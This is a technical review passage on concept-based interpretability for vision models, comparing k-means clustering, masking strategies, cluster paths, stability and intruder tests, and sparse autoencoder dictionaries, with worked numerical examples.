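One way to address these objections is to cluster the vectors at each position of the original image, as SSCCD and MCD do. This needs no cut-out segments or padding, and the groups can follow differences that the model encodes. However, the borders are as coarse as the feature grid, and each vector may contain information from elsewhere in the image. Subspace methods can also be slow, so *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) limits MCD to a random sample of 10,000 vectors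 per class. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) trains a small network to group a frozen transformer's patch vectors, but the groups partly reflect that network's training.

Lambert, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering for Explainability*, cluster channels instead of positions. The last layer of their ResNet-50 produces 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 positions for an image. They group the maps either by their overall pattern, after PCA, or by the location of their highest value. To measure a cluster's importance, they set all its maps to zero and compute

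importance = 100 × (p − p′)/p

where p is the original probability of the class and p′ is the probability after the change. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the importance is 25%. A negative value means that the cluster was lowering the probability.

Changing the activations directly avoids unnatural images, but setting a quarter of a layer to zero may create activations that the later layers have never received. Lambert and colleagues compared four clustering algorithms and found that k-means did best on the silhouette score and two similar scores. This is weak evidence that k-means finds better concepts, because these scores reward compact, separate groups, and k-means looks for compact groups.

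### Using better masks

Another response is to keep the segments but draw them with a learned segmenter. HU-MCD does this by combining SAM's masks with feature clustering. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), it finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes such as military aircraft. *ConceptScope* presents a competing method, so its assessment is not neutral, but the weakness is plausible because SAM tends to segment whole objects.

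*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model for visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak", instead of clustering. It then finds these attributes in images with a version of SAM that accepts text. It keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and pass a test of how well the masks cover the object.

For convolutional networks, ConEx also carries a segment's mask through the layers and keeps only activations that come from inside the segment. It fills a narrow strip around the segment's border with the average of neighbouring pixels, so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) tested this kind of layer masking on a ResNet-50 by removing growing shares of an image's segments. Average accuracy was 0.39 with black fill and 0.45 with layer masking,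 so some of the accuracy lost by removing segments comes from what replaces them. The 0.45 was measured without the border strip, which improved the results further.

For vision transformers, ConEx runs the model on the whole image and averages the patch vectors under the mask. This avoids padding, but the average can include information from outside the segment.

Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with ACE and MCD by revealing or masking concepts one at a time and averaging the classifier's performance across the steps. A higher score is better when concepts are revealed (insertion), and a lower score is better when they are masked (deletion).

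| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ViT-Base | Deletion, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 | 31.0 | 13.2 |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 | 33.2 | 11.9 |
| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 | 35.3 | 10.4 |

The concepts, masks and importance scores all differ between these methods, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of better masks. In a narrower test, replacing only ConEx's concept vectors with ACE's lowered the insertion score from 59.2 to 57.5 and raised the deletion score from 8.3 to 9.6, so the way the vectors are built has a modest effect.

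ConEx can only find what the language model suggests. A model asked to describe a police van would probably mention the lettering, but it's unlikely to suggest an accidental cue such as the identification codes on scanned documents. Clustering is more likely to find such cues because it doesn't rely on a person or a language model to suggest them first.

### Cluster Paths

ACE uses one layer, while Cluster Paths, which Kroeger and Bindschaedler introduced in October 2025, uses several. At each layer, it runs k-means on the activations of whole images, not of patches or segments. A new image's path is the sequence of its nearest centroids, one per layer. For example, an image nearest to centroid 2, then 5, then 1 has the path 2→5→1.

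In the cat-and-dog test, the paths followed the colour of the added patches, which suggested that the classifier was using colour as a shortcut. Kroeger and Bindschaedler confirmed this by randomising the colours. The classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%, which provided causal evidence for the shortcut. The purity of the paths, the share of images in the most common class on their path, fell from 0.96 to 0.54.

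A separate classifier, a random forest that combines many decision trees, predicts the network's answer from a path. The method's faithfulness score is how often this prediction matches the network's actual answer. The researchers measured it on a network that sorts celebrity photographs into five hair categories.

| Clusters given to the random forest | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
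| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| All layers, with 5 clusters in the final one | 81% |
| All layers, with 10 clusters in the final one | 88% |
| All layers, with 15 clusters in the final one | 90% |

The paths keep most of the information needed to predict the answer. But the final layer is so close to the answer that finer clusters there would raise agreement even if the earlier clusters were meaningless. The 78% for earlier layers is therefore better evidence about the network's intermediate steps. It still shows only a correlation, since a cluster can predict an answer without helping cause it.

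More clusters also make the paths harder to read. The number of possible paths is the product of the cluster counts, so going from 5 to 15 clusters in the final layer triples it. A vision transformer with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters in four layers has 800,000 possible paths. Of these, 28,712 occurred in ImageNet, and the 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the images.

### How stable the paths are

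Path agreement is the share of layers at which an altered image stays in its original cluster. If an image's path changes from 2→1→2→4 to 2→1→3→4, the agreement is 3/4, or 75%. The next table shows path agreement after small geometric changes to the celebrity photographs.

| Largest change | Path agreement | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in size | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| 10-degree rotation | 91.6% | 96.3% |
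| Shift of 5% of the image's width and height | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| All three | 77.4% | 90.4% |

Accuracy here seems to measure how often the network's prediction stays the same when an image is altered, because it starts at 100% for unaltered images even though the network is right on only 87% of test photographs.

With low levels of random noise, path agreement stayed at 97% or more and accuracy at 99% or more. At a higher noise level (a standard deviation of 0.25), they fell to 90% and 93%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that paths can reveal changes inside a network before its predictions go wrong.

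The two scores aren't directly comparable, though. Path agreement depends on the number of clusters, because more clusters mean more borders to cross. With one cluster per layer, it would always be 100%. An image may also change cluster only because it was already near a border. And the centroids stay fixed, so path agreement measures stability under changes to the image, not whether k-means would find the same clusters again.

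### Naming clusters with a language model

Kroeger and Bindschaedler used GPT-4o mini, a language model that accepts images, to suggest names for the transformer's clusters. They showed it grids of images whose paths matched at every layer except one, and asked for the visual feature that best distinguished each grid. The prompt limited names to three words and ruled out category names such as "dog". In the first block, the answers included "cool blue hues" and "warm red-orange tones". Clusters in a later block separated clear skies from cloudy backgrounds.

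Comparing similar paths helps isolate what one layer adds. It also makes each name depend on the comparison, so the same cluster might be named "blue" beside a red one and "smooth" beside a textured one. Some names overlapped or were too broad to be useful, such as "shapes" and "light". The researchers judged the names by inspection and didn't test them with other people.

A language model will usually produce a name even for a random set of images. An analyst can test a name by giving it to people who haven't seen the cluster and asking them to pick its members from a mixed set. If they can't do this better than chance, the name doesn't describe the cluster. The analyst can also include random groups in the naming step to see how readily the language model gives a theme to unrelated images.

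### Repeating the clustering

No single test can show that a cluster is real, recognisable and used by the model. Suppose an analyst clusters patch vectors from photographs of police vans, and one cluster covers the road. The cluster looks convincing, but the classifier's answer doesn't depend on it, as with ACE's asphalt cluster.

The analyst first checks whether the road cluster comes back in other runs. The numbering of clusters is arbitrary, so the runs have to be matched. Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In this example, the entries are cosine similarities between centroids from two runs:

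| | Run 2, X | Run 2, Y | Run 2, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Run 1, B | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Run 1, C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Pairing A with X first, because they are the most similar, leaves B with Y and gives an average similarity of 0.65. Hungarian matching pairs A with Y, B with X and C with Z, for an average of 0.81. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used this kind of matching on two seeds to choose settings for CRAFT, a concept method they compared with their own. The score for each cluster is worth reporting as well as the average, since C is much less stable than the other two. The analyst should also centre the vectors before comparing centroids.

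Rerunning k-means with a different seed tests whether it finds the same clusters in the same vectors. Rerunning it on a different sample of images also tests whether a cluster depends on a few unusual photographs. The road cluster should pass both tests because almost every image contains a road. Clusters caused by a patch's location or by artefact tokens may also pass, so a stable cluster isn't necessarily meaningful.

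### Baselines without learned features

A network with the same architecture as the model but random weights is a useful baseline because clusters can look sensible without any learning. In *Just Cluster It*, Wagner and Harmeling (2024) clustered what a software agent saw in simulated 3D spaces to estimate how often it had visited similar places. Random features worked well in the simpler environment, but features from DINO did substantially better in realistic scenes.

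An untrained network's random filters can separate a smooth grey road from a patterned wall because their pixels differ. The analyst should run the same clustering and tests on an untrained network for comparison. If the road cluster has an IoU of 0.60 with labelled roads in the trained model and 0.55 in the untrained one, training explains little of the match. A large gap would be evidence that training made the cluster match roads better, but not that the classifier uses the cluster.

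Another baseline shuffles the values of each channel among the vectors. This keeps every channel's average and spread but breaks the relationships between channels. For example, k-means with k = 2 reduces the squared error of the four vectors (0, 0), (0, 0), (10, 10) and (10, 10) by 100%. Shuffling the second channel can produce (0, 0), (0, 10), (10, 0) and (10, 10), for which the reduction is only 50%.

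If k-means finds much tighter clusters in the real vectors than in the shuffled ones, the channels vary together. That could also happen in a single long cloud, so beating this baseline doesn't prove that distinct clusters exist. The baseline shows how much apparent structure k-means finds when the channels are unrelated.

### Looking beyond the best examples

Most papers illustrate a cluster with the members nearest its centroid, but an analyst should also look at random and borderline members. A borderline member is almost as close to another centroid as to its own. If its squared distances to the two centroids are 4.0 and 4.1, a small change in the clustering could move it to the other cluster.

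A researcher can choose a name from the cluster's nearest members, use random members to estimate how often it fits, and use borderline members to find where it stops fitting. For the road cluster, the nearest patches might all be clean asphalt, while the borderline ones include pavements, grey walls and the shadow under the van. "Grey, even surface" would then be a better name than "road".

The sample has to be large enough to support the name. If 20 randomly chosen members all show asphalt, the true share of asphalt in the cluster could still be as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. The patches should come from different images, because patches from one street are not independent checks.

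Another useful check works in the other direction, by labelling some road patches and seeing which clusters they fall into. If half of them fall into another cluster, the road cluster misses at least half of the labelled road, even if most of its patches are road. None of these checks involves the model's output, so they can't show whether the classifier uses the cluster.

### Blind intruder tests

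An intruder test replaces the analyst's judgement with that of people who don't know the proposed name or which method produced each group. They see several members of a cluster and one image from outside it, and try to pick the outsider. With five members and one intruder, a random guess is right one time in six. The members should be a random sample of the cluster, since those nearest its centre are a small and unusually uniform part of it. Drawing the intruder from a neighbouring cluster makes the test harder and more informative than using an unrelated image.

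The difficulty of the question can change the result a lot. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 participants a photograph with one concept highlighted and asked them to choose the best match from five concepts for the same class. Participants chose correctly 72% of the time for ConEx, 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD, compared with 20% expected from guessing. ACE's 58% is far below its 99% in the intruder test, although the studies also used different networks and participants. ConEx's concepts started as words, which should make them easier to recognise.

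The analyst should mix in groups from the untrained network and sets of random patches as controls. If participants find the intruder 95% of the time for the trained model and 85% for the untrained one, most of the coherence doesn't come from training. The road cluster would probably score very well for both models, which would show that people see a common feature in it, but not that the classifier responds to that feature.

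### Deleting and inserting a concept

The test of whether the classifier uses the road has to change the road and measure the output. Deletion masks every patch in the cluster. Insertion starts with a blurred or blank image and restores only those patches. Suppose the analyst gets these average probabilities for "police van":

| Area changed | After masking it | After restoring it to a blurred image |
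|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Road | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Random area the same size as the road | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| "Police" lettering | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The formula from Lambert and colleagues gives the road an importance of about 1% and the lettering 39%. The random area is an essential control because masking any large part of an image can lower the probability. Masking the road lowers it even less than masking the random area, which sometimes covers part of the van. The lettering is much smaller, so it needs a separate control of the same size.

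The filling can affect these results, so the analyst should try more than one. Elisha and colleagues used black, two kinds of noise, blur and patches from other images, and the ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same. The analyst can also delete the cluster in the activations by replacing its vectors with the average vector. This leaves the image unchanged, but other patches' vectors may still contain information about the road.

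Deletion tests whether the classifier needed the concept, and insertion tests whether the concept is enough, so the two tests can give different results. If a classifier can recognise a van from either its lettering or its emergency lights, deleting one may leave the probability at 0.88, while deleting both lowers it to 0.30. Inserting either one alone would raise the probability.

A concept can therefore matter even if deleting it has little effect. ACE's three ocean surfaces are probably an example, because removing only the wavy water would leave the calm and shiny water. Before calling a concept unimportant, the analyst should delete it together with its near-duplicates and check the insertion result. For the road, this means also deleting pavements and any other cluster that shows the ground.

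If the probability still doesn't change, the analyst can report that the road has little effect on "police van" in these photographs. The same cluster could matter for another class, such as "racing car", or in images where the lettering is hidden. To check, the analyst can measure all of the classifier's outputs, including on photographs with the lettering covered.

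## When a feature vector belongs to more than one group

K-means puts a patch of brown rabbit fur in a single cluster, which could stand for rabbits, for fur or for the colour brown. If the patch is in the "rabbit" cluster, an analyst who deletes the "brown" cluster to test whether the classifier uses colour will leave this patch untouched. Smaller patches are less likely to straddle an edge, but they don't solve this problem because a patch of any size can show something that is both brown and part of a rabbit.

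A hard clustering can represent such combinations only by giving each one its own cluster, so ten animals in ten colours require 100 clusters. A method that can add an animal vector to a colour vector needs only 20 reference vectors, and it can describe a combination that never appeared in the pool.

### One equation with different constraints

Fel and colleagues extend the factorisation A ≈ UVᵀ from k-means and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to PCA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All four solve versions of one problem:

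minimise ‖A − UVᵀ‖²

A holds the feature vectors. The columns of V are called atoms and together form the dictionary. Each row of U is the code, or list of weights, for one feature vector. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to contain.

| Method | Codes (U) | Atoms (V) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | A single 1, with zeros elsewhere | Any vectors |
| PCA | Any weights, positive or negative | Unit vectors at right angles to one another |
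| NMF | Weights of zero or more | Entries of zero or more |
| SAE | A few non-zero weights, computed by a small network | Any vectors, usually of unit length |

Suppose most patches show either fur, with the vector (4, 0), or grass, with (0, 4), and a few show both, with (2, 2). K-means with k = 2 puts its centroids close to the fur and grass vectors. It has to replace (2, 2) with one of these centroids, which leaves an error of about (2, −2) or (−2, 2). This error is about as long as the vector itself, so the relative error is about 1. NMF can represent (2, 2) exactly, as 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 4).

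After centring, PCA's first direction is (0.71, −0.71), which gives fur a weight of 2.83, grass −2.83 and the mixed patch 0. This describes the vectors perfectly, but the atom represents the contrast between fur and grass rather than either one alone. Fel and colleagues add that PCA can miss a concept that is always present, such as a dog's head that appears in every picture in a class, because it adds little variation. PCA's reconstruction can also contain negative activations at a layer whose outputs are never negative.

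Their 2023 comparison on a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes also included PCA. To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, paired the concepts using Hungarian matching, and compared the directions of each matched pair. Lower is better for both error and instability.

| Method | Relative error | Instability | Share of weights that are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
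| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 | 95% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 | 44% |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0% |

The methods ranked in the same order on error and instability for two other convolutional networks. PCA necessarily has the lowest error, because no other method with the same number of atoms can have a lower squared error. The last column matters more to a person reading the result. A K-means code has one active concept and 95% zeros, which implies 20 concepts per class, and an NMF code uses about 11 of them. K-means has a 16% higher error than NMF, but its user has one concept to look at per vector instead of about 11.

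### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is designed to produce a short code that can use more than one atom. Its encoder multiplies the feature vector by a learned matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. Its decoder sums the atoms, weighted by this code. In the common TopK version, the encoder keeps only the K largest weights. If the results are 2.1, 0.3, 1.4 and −0.5 and K = 2, the code is (2.1, 0, 1.4, 0). Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together to reduce the reconstruction error.

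The dictionary usually has many more atoms than the feature vector has entries. *Into the Rabbit Hull* trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms on DINOv2's 768-entry vectors, allowing eight active atoms per token. The SAE explained over 88% of the variation in the vectors.

Some dictionary atoms would be hard to obtain from a partition. A classifier trained on DINOv2's features relied on "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active all over an image except on the object. A patch of lawn beside a rabbit can activate both "grass" and "everywhere but the rabbit". K-means would have to assign the patch to only one of these, probably grass, because the vectors for grass are similar across images.

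This flexibility comes with poor repeatability in SAEs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2 and compared runs by the average cosine similarity of matched atoms. TopK SAEs scored only 0.542. As a first approximation, the researchers took a value near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts recur and half are new. The average alone can't establish that, since it would also be 0.542 if every atom had turned by about 57 degrees. An analyst should check the similarity of each match, because an atom with a similarity of 0.95 deserves more trust than one with 0.5.

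### Keeping atoms close to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere, including in directions where no feature vector lies. Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, in which every atom must be a weighted average of real feature vectors, with weights that are zero or more and add up to 1. If an atom can use only the fur and grass vectors, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 place it at (3, 1). It can't be at (5, −1), because that would need weights of 1.25 and −0.25.

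Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would take too much computation, so they first ran k-means and averaged its 32,000 centroids instead. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance away from the weighted average. In the next table, the distance column is one minus the cosine similarity between an atom and the nearest real vector, averaged over all atoms. Semi-NMF is a form of NMF that allows negative entries in the atoms.

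| Method, on DINOv2 | Variation explained | Stability | Distance from real vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| SAE with a penalty on total weight | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE reconstructs the vectors about as well as the TopK SAE, and its atoms lie much closer to real vectors. But some of its atoms are near-duplicates, and the two most similar have a cosine similarity of 0.973, compared with 0.728 for the TopK SAE.

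### The collage test

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also tested whether each method could separate objects that appeared only in combination. They made 12 sets of artificial images. Each image was a collage of four objects chosen from its set's fixed list of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They passed each collage through a vision model, pooled the result into one vector per image, and gave every method as many atoms as there were objects on the list. For each object, they then found the atom and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present.

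| Method, on DINOv2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| K-means | 0.768 |
| PCA | 0.798 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.948 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because most objects are absent from most collages. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time, and with 9 objects it is right 56% of the time. K-means may therefore have learned very little about the individual objects.

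K-means also could not have done well on this test. Each collage contains four objects, so its pooled vector mixes all four, but k-means can put it in only one cluster. Suppose there are 20 objects and k-means finds 20 equal clusters, each containing only collages with a particular object. Each cluster holds 5% of the collages, but its object appears in 20% of them. The cluster therefore misses 15% of all collages, and even this ideal result scores only 0.85. The test shows that a partition is unsuitable for whole images with several objects. It is much weaker evidence against partitioning single patches, which often show one thing.

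Allowing several active atoms wasn't enough either, since the TopK SAE did only slightly better than PCA. The archetypal SAE's large lead is harder to explain. If pooling averages the four objects, every vector is at most a quarter ruby, and no weighted average of such vectors can be a pure ruby. The archetypal atoms therefore can't be the objects themselves, but they can still respond more strongly when their object is present, which is all the score requires. Some of the lead could also come from initialization, since the archetypal SAE's atoms started at k-means centroids and the comparison doesn't include a TopK SAE with the same start.

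### Stability or a shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung object that the shared starting point explains the stability score. In the published method, every run starts its atoms at the same k-means centroids, so two runs have identical dictionaries before training. High similarity after training may only mean that the atoms didn't move far.

They distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs that start in different places move towards the same dictionary. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the atoms.

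To separate the effects of the constraint and the starting point, they trained four versions on DINOv2 features from images of rabbits. They centred the features first because a shared offset makes unrelated atoms look similar. The table shows their distances converted to average cosine similarities, the scale used for the 0.542 and 0.927 above.

| Version | Similarity between runs | Variation explained |
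|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.567 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.757 | 54.2% |
| Archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off | 0.932 | 57.0% |
| TopK SAE started from the k-means centroids | 0.932 | 57.0% |

The last two rows match because the two versions are mathematically the same model. With the same starting point, an ordinary TopK SAE was more repeatable than the archetypal one, so the constraint isn't needed for a high score. In this test, the constraint lowered both similarity and reconstruction quality.

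In a further experiment, archetypal SAEs trained from different random starts became more alike, but less so than ordinary TopK SAEs. The average distance from each atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs, while for the TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. This experiment used a language model, so the result may not hold for DINOv2. The vision test covered one class of images and one group of settings, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that the archetypal constraint might help under other conditions.

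The objection is convincing on its main point. The runs behind the 0.927 score began with the same atoms, and the TopK runs they were compared with didn't, so the score isn't evidence that the archetypal constraint makes independent runs agree. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, such as atoms that resemble real vectors. A fixed start also helps an analyst who wants to reproduce a dictionary. But checking whether a concept returns under a fixed start is a much easier test than checking whether it returns after the analyst changes the centroids, the starting weights and the sample of images.

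### Centroids as a dictionary

K-means centroids can also serve as atoms in a code with several active weights. Kim and colleagues compared centroids from bisecting k-means with SAEs at eight layers of a ResNet-50, giving both methods eight atoms per channel. They measured the relative error, the length of the error divided by the length of the original vector. The table shows five of the layers, with the numbers of active atoms calculated from the share of zero weights they report.

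| Layer of ResNet-50 | Error, centroids | Error, SAE | Active centroids | Active SAE atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, block 2 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 11 | 77 |
| Stage 2, block 3 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 16 | 91 |
| Stage 3, block 5 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 31 | 61 |
| Stage 4, block 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 52 | 129 |
| Stage 4, block 3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 105 | 143 |

The centroids had the lower error in six of the eight layers, and the SAE won in the last two. This is not a victory for hard clustering, though. Kim and colleagues combined the centroids with Lasso, a regression method that looks for weights u that minimise

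½‖x − Vu‖² + λ‖u‖₁

Lasso's second term penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, so most weights end up at exactly zero. In the last layer, a typical vector was still a mixture of about 105 centroids. Lasso can also give a centroid a negative weight, which makes no sense as a degree of membership. A test of the partition itself would replace each vector with its nearest centroid and measure the resulting error.

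The SAE's errors in the first six layers probably come from a problem with its training or scaling. A method that returns zero for every vector has a relative error of exactly 1, so an error of 1.90 means that the reconstruction was almost twice as far from the vector as zero was. Lasso can always set all the weights to zero, so the error of its best solution never exceeds 1.

The two methods also computed their codes differently, with Lasso searching for the best weights for each vector and the SAE's encoder calculating them in a single pass. Running Lasso on the SAE's atoms as well would show whether the atoms or the encoder caused the errors. Until someone does that, the comparison supports the narrower conclusion that k-means centroids make a usable dictionary when several can be active at once. Kim and colleagues also prefer centroids because each is an average of observed vectors, so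 an analyst can check it against real examples.

### Sums of mixtures in DINOv2

The methods so far treat a concept as a point or as a direction. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that DINOv2's vectors have a different structure, called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. In this account, the model has several families of landmarks, called archetypes. One family might contain animals, another colours and a third positions in the image. A feature vector is a sum of one weighted average from each of a few families:

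x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j of family i. Within each active family, the weights zᵢⱼ are zero or more and add up to 1.

For example, let the animal family contain rabbit (4, 0, 0) and cat (0, 4, 0), and let the colour family contain brown (0, 0, 2) and white (0, 0, −2). An animal that is 75% rabbit-like and 25% cat-like contributes (3, 1, 0). A coat that is 90% brown and 10% white contributes (0, 0, 1.6), so the patch has the vector (3, 1, 1.6). If the same animal's coat were 90% white and 10% brown, the vector would be (3, 1, −1.6). Membership is soft within each family, and a patch's weights in one family don't limit its weights in the other.

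Under this hypothesis, an analyst would make a patch more rabbit-like by moving the animal part of its vector towards the rabbit archetype and stopping once it gets there. If concepts were directions, the analyst would instead keep adding the rabbit vector, which eventually gives a vector unlike any that the model produces.

Part of the argument is that the output of an attention layer is automatically a sum of weighted averages. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds up the heads' contributions. The final vectors may not have this form, because they also pass through other layers that transform them in more complicated ways.

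Some of the structure observed in DINOv2's concepts may come from the method rather than from the model. If concepts were nearly independent directions, the atoms of a good dictionary should be almost at right angles. The SAE's atoms formed groups with similar directions, and some pairs, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, pointed in opposite directions. The dictionary also concentrated on relatively few directions. But this SAE was archetypal, and the archetypal constraint itself encourages such a pattern. When Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared dictionaries on DINOv2, the stable rank, a measure of how many directions a dictionary effectively spreads over, was 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 141.6 for the TopK SAE.

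Evidence that doesn't depend on a dictionary is more persuasive. The researchers ran PCA on the patch vectors of one image at a time and found that the vectors changed smoothly across objects and surfaces, even after removing the part of each vector that encodes location. This fits with patches being blends of a few landmarks, but also with the vectors lying on a smooth curved surface that has no landmarks.

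### Concepts that form curves

A curved concept can confuse an SAE even when the SAE reconstructs every vector well. Suppose the vectors for a wheel follow a quarter of a circle as the viewpoint changes, from (1, 0) seen from the side to (0, 1) seen from the front. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe three ways in which an SAE can represent such a curve, or manifold:

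- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms rebuilds the whole curve. The atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough here. A wheel at 30 degrees has weights of 0.87 and 0.5.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own stretch of the curve. Atoms at 15, 45 and 75 degrees would each handle 30 degrees of viewpoint, one at a time.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping atoms share the work, and no small group accounts for the curve.

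K-means always splits a curve of feature vectors into separate clusters, since it assigns each vector to only one cluster. An analyst would see three clusters of wheels and might conclude that the model has three separate wheel concepts.

Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. With a dictionary of 512 atoms, the SAEs captured the shapes best when about four atoms could be active at once. The shapes shattered when the limit was lower and became diluted when it was higher. The best limit depends on the shapes, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

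They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1-8B, a language model. Concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week formed smooth curves in its vectors. The SAEs needed many more atoms to rebuild these curves than the curves have dimensions, which indicates dilution. For years, some atoms responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. None of these experiments used a vision model, so the wheel only illustrates what might happen in one.

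The results suggest another reason SAE dictionaries differ between runs. Many different sets of atoms can cover the same curve equally well. One run might place its wheel atoms at 15, 45 and 75 degrees and another at 0, 30, 60 and 90. If atoms are matched one to one, three of the second run's atoms would each closely match one from the first, but the fourth would have to pair with an atom for something else. Its low score would make it look like a new concept, even though both runs had found the same wheel. Comparing the planes that the two groups of atoms span would be fairer, but the analyst must first work out which atoms belong together.

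Clustering the atoms by cosine similarity is the obvious way to do that, and it worked badly. Atoms that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with an Ising model, which comes from physics and describes which atoms are active together:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Each sᵢ is 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often the atom is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other, after allowing for the other atoms. Strong negative couplings, like strong positive ones, can link atoms on the same curve, because the atoms of a shattered curve exclude one another. For colours, days and temperatures, these couplings separated the atoms into the right groups much more clearly than cosine similarity did. The test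 used only three atoms per concept, and Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of grouping as an unreliable workaround.

They would prefer a method that looks for whole geometric objects from the start. One way to do this within the shared equation is to sort the atoms into blocks and limit the number of active blocks, while allowing any weights inside them. Sparse subspace clustering, which gives each vector one plane, is the special case with a single active block. It can represent the wheel's whole curve as one concept, but it still has to group the brown rabbit with either brown things or rabbits. Allowing two or three active blocks would let the rabbit belong to both groups, but would add more settings to choose.

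### When one cluster per vector is enough

A partition suits a map of regions, which needs one colour per patch. It also works well for identifying the main content of each patch, such as sky, fur or grass. The mixed patches then lie mostly along borders, and the analyst can leave them out when naming the clusters.

The analyst can measure what the partition loses by rebuilding each vector first from its nearest centroid and then from the best combination of two or three. If the relative error falls only from 0.50 to 0.47, most vectors are close to a single centroid, or differ from it in ways that the other centroids can't describe. If it falls to 0.25, many vectors are mixtures. For a classifier, passing the rebuilt vectors through the remaining layers and comparing the predictions with the original ones is more informative. If the nearest centroids alone preserve 95% of the predictions,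 the partition keeps most of the information the predictions depend on, even if the reconstruction error is high.

The clusters themselves can also show that feature vectors belong to more than one group. For example, separate clusters for brown rabbits, white rabbits, brown dogs and white dogs suggest that animal and colour vary independently. With four clusters, the analyst can still study colour by deleting both brown clusters. With ten animals and ten colours, studying brown involves ten clusters, some of which may be too small to be reliable.

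When a feature vector belongs to more than one group, the simplest next step is to keep the k-means centroids and represent the vector as a combination of a few of them, with nonnegative weights. NMF is another option if the activations are never negative. An SAE is worth the extra work when the pool of vectors is very large or the analyst is looking for thousands of overlapping concepts, provided that the atoms of interest reappear when the SAE is trained from different initializations.
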